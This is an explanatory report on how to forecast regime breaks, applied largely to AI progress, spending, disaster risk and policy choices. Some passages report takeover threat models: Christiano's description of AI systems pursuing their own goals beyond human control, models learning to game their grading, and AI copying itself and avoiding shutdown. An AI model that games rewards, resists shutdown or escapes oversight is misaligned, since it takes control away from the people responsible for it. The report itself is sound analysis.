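Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw language model predicts text, may be the steadiest record. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's losses in November. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both curves fall over time. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Reasoning models got much of their ability from that stage, so an analyst who watched only the loss could have missed the largest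 recent change in the trend.

Spending on data centres has a long record too, but investors have lately begun to doubt it. Shares in data-centre and cloud companies slid in October after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning from the research firm Gartner, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*. The forecasts for 2027 have moved less than the shares:

- After a similar slide in July, the research firm TrendForce expected nine large cloud companies to spend $887 billion in 2026 and about $1.3 trillion in 2027 (*Tech stock sell-off tests AI hype* (2026)).
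- TrendForce later raised those figures to $957 billion and more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
- The bank UBS expected growth of only 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, a forecast reported by Read, in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. On TrendForce's base, that would mean about $1.2 trillion in 2027.

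The no-change forecast for 2027 is $957 billion, and repeating 2026's 106% growth gives almost $2 trillion. Both professional forecasts lie between these figures and differ from each other by less than a third. Signed contracts explain much of this agreement. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has largely sold its capacity through 2027 and that Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium.

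Forecasts diverge after 2027. Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower said in November that total spending on data centres up to 2030 might be $3 trillion to $4 trillion, not the $7 trillion her firm had projected. If TrendForce is right about 2027, Link's lower range leaves $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion for 2028 to 2030 combined, so annual spending would have to fall by almost half or more, which would be a regime break. The two totals may not count quite the same things. A loss of confidence alone could cause such a fall, since CoreWeave, for one, still loses money and depends on lenders who watch one another.

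The use of AI at work looks like a routine question, at least for forecasts a year ahead. The record is short, but forecasters can compare it with those of many older technologies. Adoption also depends on millions of decisions in separate firms, so one hidden threshold is unlikely to matter much. Consumers can adopt AI quickly, as they did when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but firms have to change contracts, training and habits. Next year's figure will probably continue this year's rise.

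### A disaster, a law, a treaty and a scare

Suppose a "large AI-caused disaster" means one that kills at least a hundred people and that investigators blame mainly on an AI system. If none has happened in the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is very little evidence about how likely one is. Even if the chance were 53% each year, four years would pass without one about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ is roughly 0.05). A forecaster has to use a reference class of other events, and industrial accidents, software failures in aircraft and cyberattacks would all give different rates.

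Near misses could help, because there are more of them, but companies have reasons to keep them quiet. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the intruders reached internal messages or shared code. How many minor incidents will happen next year is a fairly routine question, but when the first disaster will happen is not.

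Congress has never passed a binding AI licensing law, which would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing a powerful model. For the next few months a no-change forecast is close to safe, because a bill has to pass through committees and public votes, where forecasters can see support build. Over five years the answer depends on events. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and in 1938 Congress required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If an AI law also depends on a disaster, forecasting when it will pass is as hard as forecasting when the disaster will happen.

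An international agreement to slow AI development is harder still. Each government would want to know that the others were slowing down too, so the problem has the same threshold structure as a revolt, except that those hiding their intentions are a few governments and companies. Arms-control treaties are the obvious reference class, but Makrehchi (2025) warns in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that treaty-making may be too slow for software.

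Talk of restraint has come mostly from companies. Pachocki proposed that each company adopt common limits and not cross them until its ability to understand and monitor AI had caught up. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but says few people share his view that they should. Neither would be an agreement between states. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026) reports that he expects progress to speed up with help from AI itself. A no-change forecast for next year will probably be right, but it doesn't show what would bring an agreement about.

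Public alarm is a mixed case. Concern usually changes slowly from poll to poll, and forecasts of a jump in 2025 were too high by a factor of three. But in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about human extinction, and public attention surged. An earlier surge followed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in May 2023. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the head of the United Nations proposed measures on AI within two weeks of the statement. Two surges in about four years imply a roughly 40% chance of another next year, though two cases are a very weak basis for any rate.

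The trigger is much harder to foresee. Employees who share a colleague's worries have careers to protect and are bound by confidentiality agreements, so they may speak only after someone else has. Outsiders can't know beforehand how many such employees there are.

### Trend lines and normal technology

The largest dispute is about whether and when AI will transform the economy or escape human control. The two sides disagree about the facts and about whether this question is routine or a regime break. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute depends less on technical knowledge than on views of history, including how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology and what path it usually takes.

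Trend extrapolators treat the question as routine by picking a measure that has grown steadily and projecting when it will reach a level that seems high enough. They have had successes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written early in 2026, calculated that AI agents could manage week-long projects by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent acceleration lasted. The acceleration did last, and METR's November update put the best models at that level on schedule.

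The weak point of trend extrapolation is the threshold at which the trend is supposed to matter. Nobody knows what AI time horizon, if any, is enough to transform an economy. Fisher and Severini's oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a law of all technological change. He later predicted that progress would become a vertical line by 2025. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a better version, in which each technology levels off but a new one takes over, so the total keeps growing exponentially. Even so, forecast dates have been unstable. The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, a larger shift than is usual for a routine quantity.

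Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as "normal technology", also think the past is a good guide, but they look to earlier technologies such as electricity. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as firms reorganise their work and regulators hold it back where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to remain in control throughout. A normal technology in their sense can still be important, as electricity was. Studies of American factories found that productivity gains came two to four decades after the first use of electricity.

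On this view, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right, because the researcher is forecasting what AI can do in a laboratory and the economist is forecasting its effect on the economy. The argument is strong for jobs and growth, although software spreads through the internet far faster than electric motors spread through factories. It is less reassuring about whether people can control AI, because a dangerous system could do harm from inside the company that built it, before any customer had used it.

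### The feedback loop

Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class also contains no technology that could do research. People who expect explosive progress start from this difference. AI research is mostly work on computers, and better AI can do more of that work, which improves AI further.

Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast research gets harder. Let r be the number of times research output doubles for each doubling of research effort. Computer chips have a long enough record to measure r. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman discusses figures that show transistor density growing by 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by 7%. At those rates, density doubles in about 2.3 years and the number of researchers in about 10.2, so r is about 4.4. Shulman puts it at four to five.

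For software the value is much less certain. Suppose AI takes over all the research, so that effort grows in step with the quality of the software. The length of each doubling is then the length of the one before it, multiplied by

2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, every doubling is quicker than the last. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows.

Critics of the loop object that research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips, which AI can't multiply as fast as it can copy itself. A simple way to account for this is to assume that doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips less than doubles useful effort. If useful effort rises by only 32%, a factor of 2^0.4, the multiplier becomes 2^(1/r − 0.4). The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

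| Assumption | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2, and experiments are no obstacle | 0.71 | 34 months |
| r = 1, and experiments are no obstacle | 1 | 60 months |
| r = 0.5, and experiments are no obstacle | 2 | 31 years |
| r = 2, but experiments limit research | 1.07 | 69 months |

If r is 2 and nothing gets in the way, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so some assumption must fail before then. A shortage of chips alone turns that acceleration into a slight slowdown. Both sides can therefore agree on r and still disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down.

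Tom Davidson, who built an influential model of the loop, concluded that AI could go from slightly speeding up research to replacing human researchers within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that his results depend mostly on two uncertain inputs: how fast AI can automate research tasks, and where that automation stops. No outsider has systematically replicated the model. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run Epoch AI, are among the doubters. In a 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they put AGI three decades off and gave reasons not to expect explosive growth.

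More evidence has come from inside the companies since then, and it is mixed. Kaplan writes that better algorithms, not more computing power, account for most of the recent growth in what models can do, which supports the case for a loop that runs on software. But he also supports the critics' view by calling computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

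Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the most direct figures. The company estimates, using ratings by its models, that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI did its share instantly and changed nothing else, research would run 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain today may be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. By the same formula, research would run ten times as fast at a 90% share and a hundred times as fast at 99%, so the last part of the climb matters most. Six months of data on the bottom quarter of the range can't show whether AI's share will rise that far, or how quickly.

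### Gradual does not mean slow

People who accept the loop still disagree about how much warning it would give. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects very little, because he thinks a system could pass some threshold and go from limited to far beyond human ability before AI had changed the economy much. Christiano has long held the gradual view, in which people put weaker systems to work and growth speeds up before far more capable ones arrive. In 2018 he proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

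Much of their argument concerned AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky saw it as a sudden leap. Christiano answered that few people had invested in Go, so large gains were still easy to find, and that leaps should be smaller where many people have already spent a lot. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is near a trillion dollars, so by his reasoning jumps should be small from now on. Defenders of the sudden view reply that past investment doesn't determine whether a far better algorithm exists.

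The public record favours Christiano's view so far. Forecasting AI Futures estimates that the jump at Mythos Preview packed over eight months of progress into two, putting it about half a year ahead of the old pace. But progress that looks gradual inside a company can look sudden outside it. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made this point about AlphaGo, which improved steadily in private until the public saw all of that progress at once on the day Lee Sedol lost.

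Gradual progress can also be extremely fast. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double ten times in three years and grow about a thousandfold. A horizon of one working week would grow to about 20 working years without a jump at any point.

Christiano's own forecasts show the same thing. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his description of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. One of his reasons for worry, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading.

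A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year at the current pace. The figures are reasonably consistent. A constant hazard rate that reaches 50% in three years is about 21% a year, well above 10%, as it should be for his full-speed case.

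These estimates would be hard to reconcile with his own test from 2018. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes 19% annual growth. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year or so afterwards, output would not have doubled over a four-year period first. By his test, the change would count as sudden, even though the scores leading up to it had risen smoothly.

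Christiano told Patel that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, along with METR's findings, had changed his view. Both mostly concern work that a computer can check, so they are weaker evidence about systems that would have to outmanoeuvre people in the world. Patel also pointed out that AI revenue growth has been slowing, which is awkward for anyone who expects the economy to give warning. Perhaps the warning will come later than the gradual view implied, or perhaps the danger is further away than Christiano thinks, and one year of revenue isn't enough to tell which.

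### Is this only hindsight?

Anyone can call a question a regime break once the break has happened. The reader who wrote about AlphaGo made a similar objection to the gradual view, arguing that after any event somebody can find a measure or a range of years on which a straight line fits. The five tests would have the same problem if a forecaster could choose the record afterwards.

A forecaster can apply two of the tests today. She can count past cases, and she can run an out-of-sample test on the record and compare the result with a no-change forecast. She can only partly check for thresholds, concealment and feedback in advance. She can see that employees have reasons to keep quiet, or that AI has begun to do AI research, but not how many employees are waiting to speak or whether r is above 1.

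The hardest test to apply is whether the causes have stayed the same. Some changes are obvious at the time, such as the release of the first reasoning model in September 2024, but nobody knew in 2005 that the instability model's most accurate years were over.

The tests would have had a mixed record on questions forecasters have already answered. In mid-2025, they would have classified the Millennium Prize question as a regime break, because the question itself introduced a new cause. They would also have classified AI companies' revenue as routine, but forecasts of it were off by almost half. Two cases chosen in hindsight prove little. A fair trial would require recording how the tests classify questions before the outcomes are known.

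Makrehchi offers five tests of a different kind, for whether AI as a whole has left its old pattern. Two of them are whether simple scaling models suddenly fail across many fields, and whether changes overwhelm schools, courts and labour markets within months. These are good ways to recognise a break that is under way, but they come too late for a forecast. Two others give the opposite result from this report's tests on AI research. Computing power is still scarce, and people still supervise the AI systems that do the research, so by Makrehchi's standard the old pattern holds. But the loop that worries Christiano would also go through a stage with scarce computing power and human supervision before it led to a break.

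Two careful analysts could apply every test and still disagree, most often about the reference class. For spending on data centres after 2027, one might compare it with a decade of steady growth in cloud computing, and the other with the railway and telecoms booms, which ended in crashes. For AI research, one might treat Claude as the latest in a line of tools, after compilers and search engines, whose help the old trend already includes. The other might say that no earlier tool could lead a project. Anthropic's 26% doesn't settle this, because it depends on what the company's models classify as leading.

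## How should a forecaster answer a regime-break question?

Analysts who disagree about the reference class still have to give an answer. On a regime-break question, they should drop the date from their answer first.

### A yearly chance instead of a date

Suppose a trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any year, which is its hazard rate. The chance of a break within five years is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Extending the trend for five years therefore gives a conditional forecast, which applies only if the trend lasts that long (a 59% chance).

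Suppose a trend that has lasted until now has a 10% chance of breaking in each year it continues. The chance that the break comes in the first year is then 10%, in the second 9% and in the third 8.1%. The next year is always the most likely one for the break, yet the trend has a better than even chance of lasting six years. A forecast that gave only a single date would not convey both facts.

A forecaster can estimate the rate of regime breaks by counting past ones. Castle and colleagues tested British economic growth from the 1950s to 2011 for sudden shifts and labelled about ten episodes, including the oil-crisis crash of the 1970s and the Great Recession. That is one every five or six years, or about 18% a year. METR's time-horizon record contains one clear change of slope in nearly eight years, which suggests 13% a year, but a single break in that time is consistent with any annual rate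 from under 1% to about 50%.

A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly rate of regime breaks shouldn't use the average rate to forecast several years ahead. Suppose she thinks 2% and 18% are equally likely. The chance of a break within five years is then 36%, whereas a constant rate of 10%, the average, would give 41%. Each calm year is also evidence for the lower rate, so after five of them her estimate for the next year should fall to 6.7%.

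The method fails when the rate changes for reasons the count doesn't capture. For example, the risk of renewed fighting falls steeply as a peace lasts longer, and the chance of a break in AI progress may be rising as AI does more of the research. A forecaster can give each year its own rate, but she is then relying on a theory of the causes instead of the count.

### One distribution for the trend and the break

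People also need to know what would happen after a break. The forecaster can work out the result of a break in each year, weight it by the chance of a break in that year, and add the result if the trend survives, weighted by the chance that it does. For example, a quantity might stand at 100 and grow by 20% a year, with a 10% chance each year of a break that is equally likely to stop growth or double the growth rate to 40%.

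| When the trend breaks | Chance | Value after five years if growth stops | Value after five years if growth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10.0% | 100 | 538 |
| Year 2 | 9.0% | 120 | 461 |
| Year 3 | 8.1% | 144 | 395 |
| Year 4 | 7.3% | 173 | 339 |
| Year 5 | 6.6% | 207 | 290 |
| Not within five years | 59.0% | 249 | 249 |

Extending the trend gives 249, which is also the median of the combined distribution. But the outcome has about an 80% chance of falling between 144 and 395, and ordinary yearly variation would widen that range. If every break stopped growth, the median would still be 249, while the average would fall to 206. A forecaster who reports only a median can therefore ignore the break without changing her number.

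*postshock* (2026), which introduces software for forecasting after sudden shocks, mentions a fuller version of this method from 2006. In it, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann model how often breaks happen, how long they last and how large they are, then average over the possible paths of future breaks. The method's weak point is estimating the size of a break. Britain's past booms and busts give some idea of how large the next one will be, but there is no record of what happens to growth when AI starts doing AI research on its own.

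### Correcting for recent errors

Many breaks will still surprise a forecaster, so she needs a way to recover from them. She can rebuild her model often, as Mueller and Rauh did every month, but that may not be enough. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, explains that many economic models assume a quantity will return to its long-run level. After a lasting shift, these models keep forecasting a return to the old level, so they keep being wrong in the same direction.

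Hendry, Clements and Castle recommend correcting such forecasts. The most common method is intercept correction, which their textbook chapter *Seeing into the Future* describes as adding a recent error to put the forecast "back on track". After the shift in the earlier toy example, the old rule was 3 too low every time. A forecaster who adds last year's error to this year's forecast is 3 too low only once and right on average afterwards, even if she doesn't know why the rule failed.

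Adding last year's error to this year's forecast corrects for a shift but also adds noise. Suppose the outcome varies by chance each year with a standard deviation of 1. If there has been no break, last year's error was pure chance, and the correction raises the typical error from 1 to √2, or 1.41. After a shift of 3, the typical error is √(1 + 3²), or 3.16, without the correction and 1.41 with it. The correction therefore reduces the typical error only when the shift is larger than one standard deviation. Using the average of the last four errors instead lowers the typical error to 1.12 when there has been no break, but it takes four years to correct fully for a shift.

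Castle and colleagues compare intercept correction to insurance, and in their tests on British data it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A simple model's forecasts of annual growth from 2008 to mid-2011 were 1.1 percentage points too high on average. Intercept correction cut that to 0.1 and reduced the typical error from 1.65 points to 0.98. Unemployment kept to its old pattern, however, and the correction raised one model's typical error for 2009 to 2014 from 0.90 points to 1.10.

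The correction works only if errors tend to persist. In the simulations from *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), it reduced the average squared error by 38% to 45% after breaks that made the series more persistent, but increased it by 11% to 21% after breaks that made the series less persistent.

Throwing away old data is not a reliable way to handle a regime break. *SynForecast* (2026) compares forecasts of 300 artificial monthly series with forecasts of copies that are identical except for one sudden jump. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older jumps but did badly when the jump fell within those months. A method that used the whole history handled a six-month-old jump far better.

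Intercept correction would have worked well on METR's time horizon this year. Multiplying the old trend's figure for December by 1.95, the ratio Akimov calculated for Claude Opus 4.6, gives somewhat under 39 hours. That is close to the roughly 40 hours that the best models have reached, and much closer than Cotra's revised guess. But this is one case picked afterwards, and the February measurement could easily have been an overestimate.

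The correction also can't fully handle a change of slope. Suppose the doubling time fell a year ago from seven months to four, and a forecaster still using the old trend makes a forecast for six months from now. Her forecast will be too low by a factor of 3.8, or by 1.6 if she corrects for the latest error.

### Tracking the model's own accuracy

A run of bad forecasts can be a sign that a forecaster's model is failing, well before she knows why. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a review, covers the surprise loss, which is a model's error on new data minus its average error on the data used to build it. The surprise loss should stay near zero while the old patterns hold. If it stays well above zero, either the patterns have changed or the model was overfitted from the start.

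The 2010 instability model shows how slowly this warning comes for rare events. In the model's best decade, 14% of onsets occurred outside the fifth of countries it rated riskiest. A model that accurate would miss at least three of the next five onsets only about 2% of the time, so three misses would have been a strong warning. At the model's later accuracy, the chance of that many misses was about 76%. Five onsets take about three years, so anyone keeping score from 2005 might have had the warning by 2008, whereas Bowlsby and colleagues published their retest in 2019.

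### Questions that would change the answer

Sometimes a forecaster can see a break coming. According to Castle and colleagues, this requires a predictable break, relevant information that arrives in time, a model that uses it, a way to choose that model, and a forecast accurate enough to be useful. Specialists on nuclear weapons had most of this in 1997, when India and Pakistan were visibly close to a bomb. Nobody had it for Tunisia in 2010, if Kuran is right that the crucial facts were people's private thresholds for joining a protest.

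For long-range questions about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has used conditional questions to look for the most useful information. A forecaster gives her probability of a distant outcome, then says what it would become if some nearer event did or did not happen. In the institute's example, she gives a 25% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 and a 20% chance that the nearer event happens. She would lower her estimate of catastrophe to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average of these two estimates must equal her current one (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%). Measured by the log score, learning whether the event happened would remove about 5% of her uncertainty about catastrophe on average.

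In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to compare questions. They interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI risk, about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters made the conditional forecasts. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the average one from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

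The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. These figures come from eight people who spent no more than a minute on each forecast, so the ranking is more useful than the exact percentages.

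The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* also looked for questions whose answers would settle a disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Based on the participants' forecasts, learning the answer would shrink a typical gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

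Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were not strong indicators for either group. The benchmark questions that forecasters answer best may therefore be little help in judging the long-run risk. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the attention AI risk got from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

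### Joining scenarios to forecasts

A list of indicators is more useful if it is clear what each one indicates. Scenario planners describe several possible futures in detail but usually don't say how likely each is, while forecasters give probabilities for narrow questions that may not matter much. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose that planners write the scenarios and forecasters then answer clusters of short-range questions that would help tell the scenarios apart.

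One example starts from four futures for China in 2050 that the research organisation RAND had described as triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Economic growth above 10% in 2023 would have been a sign of a triumphant China. But growth that fast was so unlikely beforehand that the actual figure, about 5%, could hardly have changed anyone's mind. By the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, asking whether growth would exceed 10% was worth very little.

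In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman (2026) break each scenario into its causes and the signals that would precede it, turn the signals into questions, and keep the most informative questions. If a question resolves in a surprising way, planners revise the scenarios.

Forecasters can easily make mistakes when combining signals. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up, and then sees three signals that are each twice as likely in that scenario as otherwise. If the signals are independent, her estimate should rise to 67%. If all three come from one cause, such as a single new model, they count as one signal and her estimate should rise only to 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute says it does not know how strongly its own questions are correlated.

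So far there is little evidence that combining scenarios with crowd forecasts on near-term questions improves long-range forecasts. *Future Indices* describes an early attempt called Foretell, a pilot by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that used such forecasts to assess larger scenarios. RAND ran its successor, which has closed after scoring 298 questions over seven seasons. The archive ranks forecasters by accuracy, but a good score on the near-term questions doesn't show that those questions pointed to the right scenario.

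### Using different kinds of model together

Forecasters can also guard against a break by using models that would not all fail for the same reason. *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (Goldstone, 2008) recommends comparing the task force's statistical model with a country expert's analysis and using each to question the other. The statistical model wrongly rated the Gambia unstable for years. An expert could have explained that the government lived off smuggling and re-exports to neighbouring countries whose currency was overvalued. Senegal closed its border in 1993, France devalued the currency in January 1994, and the army seized power that July. An analyst who knew how the government had stayed stable could have seen that, after the border closure and devaluation, the model's rating might be right.

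Goldstone overstates how reliable a forecast is when two models agree. He reasons that if each is 80% accurate and they are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, so a joint prediction of instability is 96% reliable. But crises are rare. At a base rate of 2%, one model's alarms are right 7.5% of the time, and alarms from both are right about 25% of the time. That is a large gain, but real models share data and errors, so the true gain is smaller.

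Averaging several forecasts is simpler. In Castle and colleagues' tests, the method that forecast unemployment best was the worst at forecasting growth. The average of all the methods came fifth out of 13 on both, which is a good result for a forecaster who doesn't know whether a break has happened.

### Is a number false precision?

Many analysts object to putting numbers on such questions. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, says that intelligence analysts do quite well when they extrapolate from the present, but that when there is a break from the norm, "even the most seasoned analyst regresses to throwing darts". On this view, a figure such as 13% a year makes a guess look more reliable than it is.

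The usual argument against refusing to give a number is that the resulting decision still implies one. Suppose a government declines to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would prevent a $50 billion loss. If it cares only about expected cost, it is acting as if the chance of the loss were below 2%. Lawfare, a national security site, recounts that in 1973 Henry Kissinger called policymaking a matter of complicated bets and wished for "estimates of the relevant betting odds". Goldstone adds that a forecaster has to commit to a number before anyone can compare her with a model or check her record.

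The reply is right that a decision implies something about the odds, but here it implies only that they are below 2%. A forecaster may be able to tell which side of 2% the chance is on without being able to defend 0.5% against 1%. (Taleb's separate objection, that a probability says nothing about the size of the damage, applies even to an exact figure.)

A range is the right answer when the evidence can't narrow it further, and it is enough when the decision would be the same at both ends. One person whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 0.1% and less than 50%. That range is enough to decide on a precaution worth taking above 0.05%, but not on one worth taking only above 2%. Similarly, a sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity call for the same response.

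A forecaster should answer "no usable reference class" when there are no comparable cases and the nearest substitutes give rates so different that they would lead to different decisions. The clearest example is the question of when AI research will speed itself up. The forecaster can still give conditional forecasts and name the evidence that would change them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests revising any assumption that AGI is far off once AI has largely automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate for August, on its own measure, was 26%. If a tournament requires a probability, the forecaster should give one and label it a judgement.

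Rarity alone doesn't justify that answer. War in a country that has been calm for ten years is a regime break, but Mueller and Rauh's records cover many such countries, and the base rate for those countries is a good starting point.

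## What should policymakers do about events that cannot be dated?

A yearly probability is often enough for a decision, even without a date. The cost-loss rule, which comes from weather forecasting, shows how to use it. If acting costs C and would avert a loss of L, a policymaker should act when the probability p of the event satisfies

p > C/L.

A town that can spend $1 million on sandbags to prevent $20 million of flood damage should do so whenever the chance of a flood is above 5%.

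L is the loss the action would avert, which may be much smaller than the total loss. If a crisis costs $1 billion and a mediation mission prevents one crisis in five, L is $200 million.

### Acting on the instability model's alarms

In its best decade, the task force's 2010 model raised 251 alarms, of which 18 were correct, a precision of 7.2%. Acting on every alarm was therefore worthwhile only if L was more than about 14 times C. If a mission costs $10 million and L is $200 million, L is 20 times C. The table applies these invented costs to the model's record and assumes that the model raised about as many alarms in 2005–2014 as before.

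| Alarms acted on | Missions | Onsets flagged | Cost | Loss averted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of the ranking, 1995–2004 | 251 | 18 | $2,510m | $3,600m | $1,090m |
| Top tenth only, 1995–2004 | about 125 | 14 | $1,250m | $2,800m | $1,550m |
| Top fifth, 2005–2014 | about 250 | 6 | $2,500m | $1,200m | −$1,300m |

In the first decade, the government would have done better with half as many missions. Countries in the second tenth of the ranking had an onset rate of only about 3%, below the 5% needed to justify a mission at these costs, even though the rate for the whole list was above 5%. An official should apply the rule to each country's own risk, not to the list's average.

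When the hits fell to six of 17 onsets, precision fell to about 2.4%, and L would have had to be about 42 times C. The list was still slightly better than picking countries at random, which would have been right 1.4% of the time. But the officials sending the missions might not have noticed the change, because about 93% of the alarms were false in the decade when the model worked well and about 98% in the decade when it did not.

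### What governments did with the warnings

The task force aimed to give two years' warning. In *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, Marshall (2008), who had been a member for ten years, argues that earlier warning gives governments more options. He thinks helping weak localities manage their own conflicts generally works better than intervening from a distance, but it takes time. He proposes using global models to identify the riskier countries for analysts to monitor closely. Monitoring is cheap, so it can be worthwhile even if only 2.4% of warnings prove correct.

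Margolis (2012), giving his own view and not the agency's in the CIA's journal, judged in *Estimating State Instability* that such models had "helped to sound alarms, but not to develop policies, plans, or strategies". One reason was that they estimated the probability of instability but not its form. A general warning about Libya would not have helped Western governments decide whether to prepare for repression, a coup or a civil war. The task force had found that one model could predict several kinds of crisis, which was convenient for the statisticians but did not tell officials which kind to plan for.

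Margolis also complained that too few models passed the "warm Pepsi test", which a model passes if it provides something an official couldn't get from a bright undergraduate in exchange for a warm Pepsi. Officials did not need a complex model to learn that Somalia was fragile. The rankings could mislead experts in the cases where they might have needed help. Between 2007 and 2010, four indices of current instability rated at least 30 other countries, and sometimes more than 100, as more unstable than each of Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria.

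Almost two weeks into Egypt's protests in 2011, an American official told the *New York Times* that two years of strategy sessions on the Middle East had never considered that Egypt might become unstable. The planners could have prepared for that without a better forecast, though one would have helped. A contingency plan takes a few people's time, so a 1% yearly chance of upheaval in a country as important as Egypt would have justified writing one.

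Margolis proposed that analysts rate trends in a state's authority, adaptability and legitimacy, and then describe the most likely and the most dangerous kinds of crisis. Planners would prepare for the first and hedge against the second. He concedes that the method would probably predict crises less accurately than the models. He thinks it would have helped in 2011, but he made that judgement in hindsight.

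The task force never had a high public profile. Marshall attributes this largely to its links with the CIA, and notes that by 2008 it had not published its findings in any major professional journal. Nobody can make new forecasts with its 2010 model, and the best-known public forecasts now come from VIEWS. In 2025 the American government moved to close two other offices that looked ahead. In March the defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to dissolve its Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-run military competition, and to plan a replacement. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the government's *Global Trends* reports.

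### Preparing for either future

The least expensive way to prepare for an AI regime break that cannot be dated is to adopt policies that would be useful whether or not it comes. Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, helps find such policies. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future.

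A small example with two futures shows the idea. The costs are invented and are in billions of dollars. The "break" is a sudden acceleration of AI that leads to serious harm.

| Policy | Cost if there is no break | Cost if there is a break |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing extra | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare (outside auditors, emergency powers, better cyber defences) | 4 | 34 |
| Limit AI development now | 30 | 10 |

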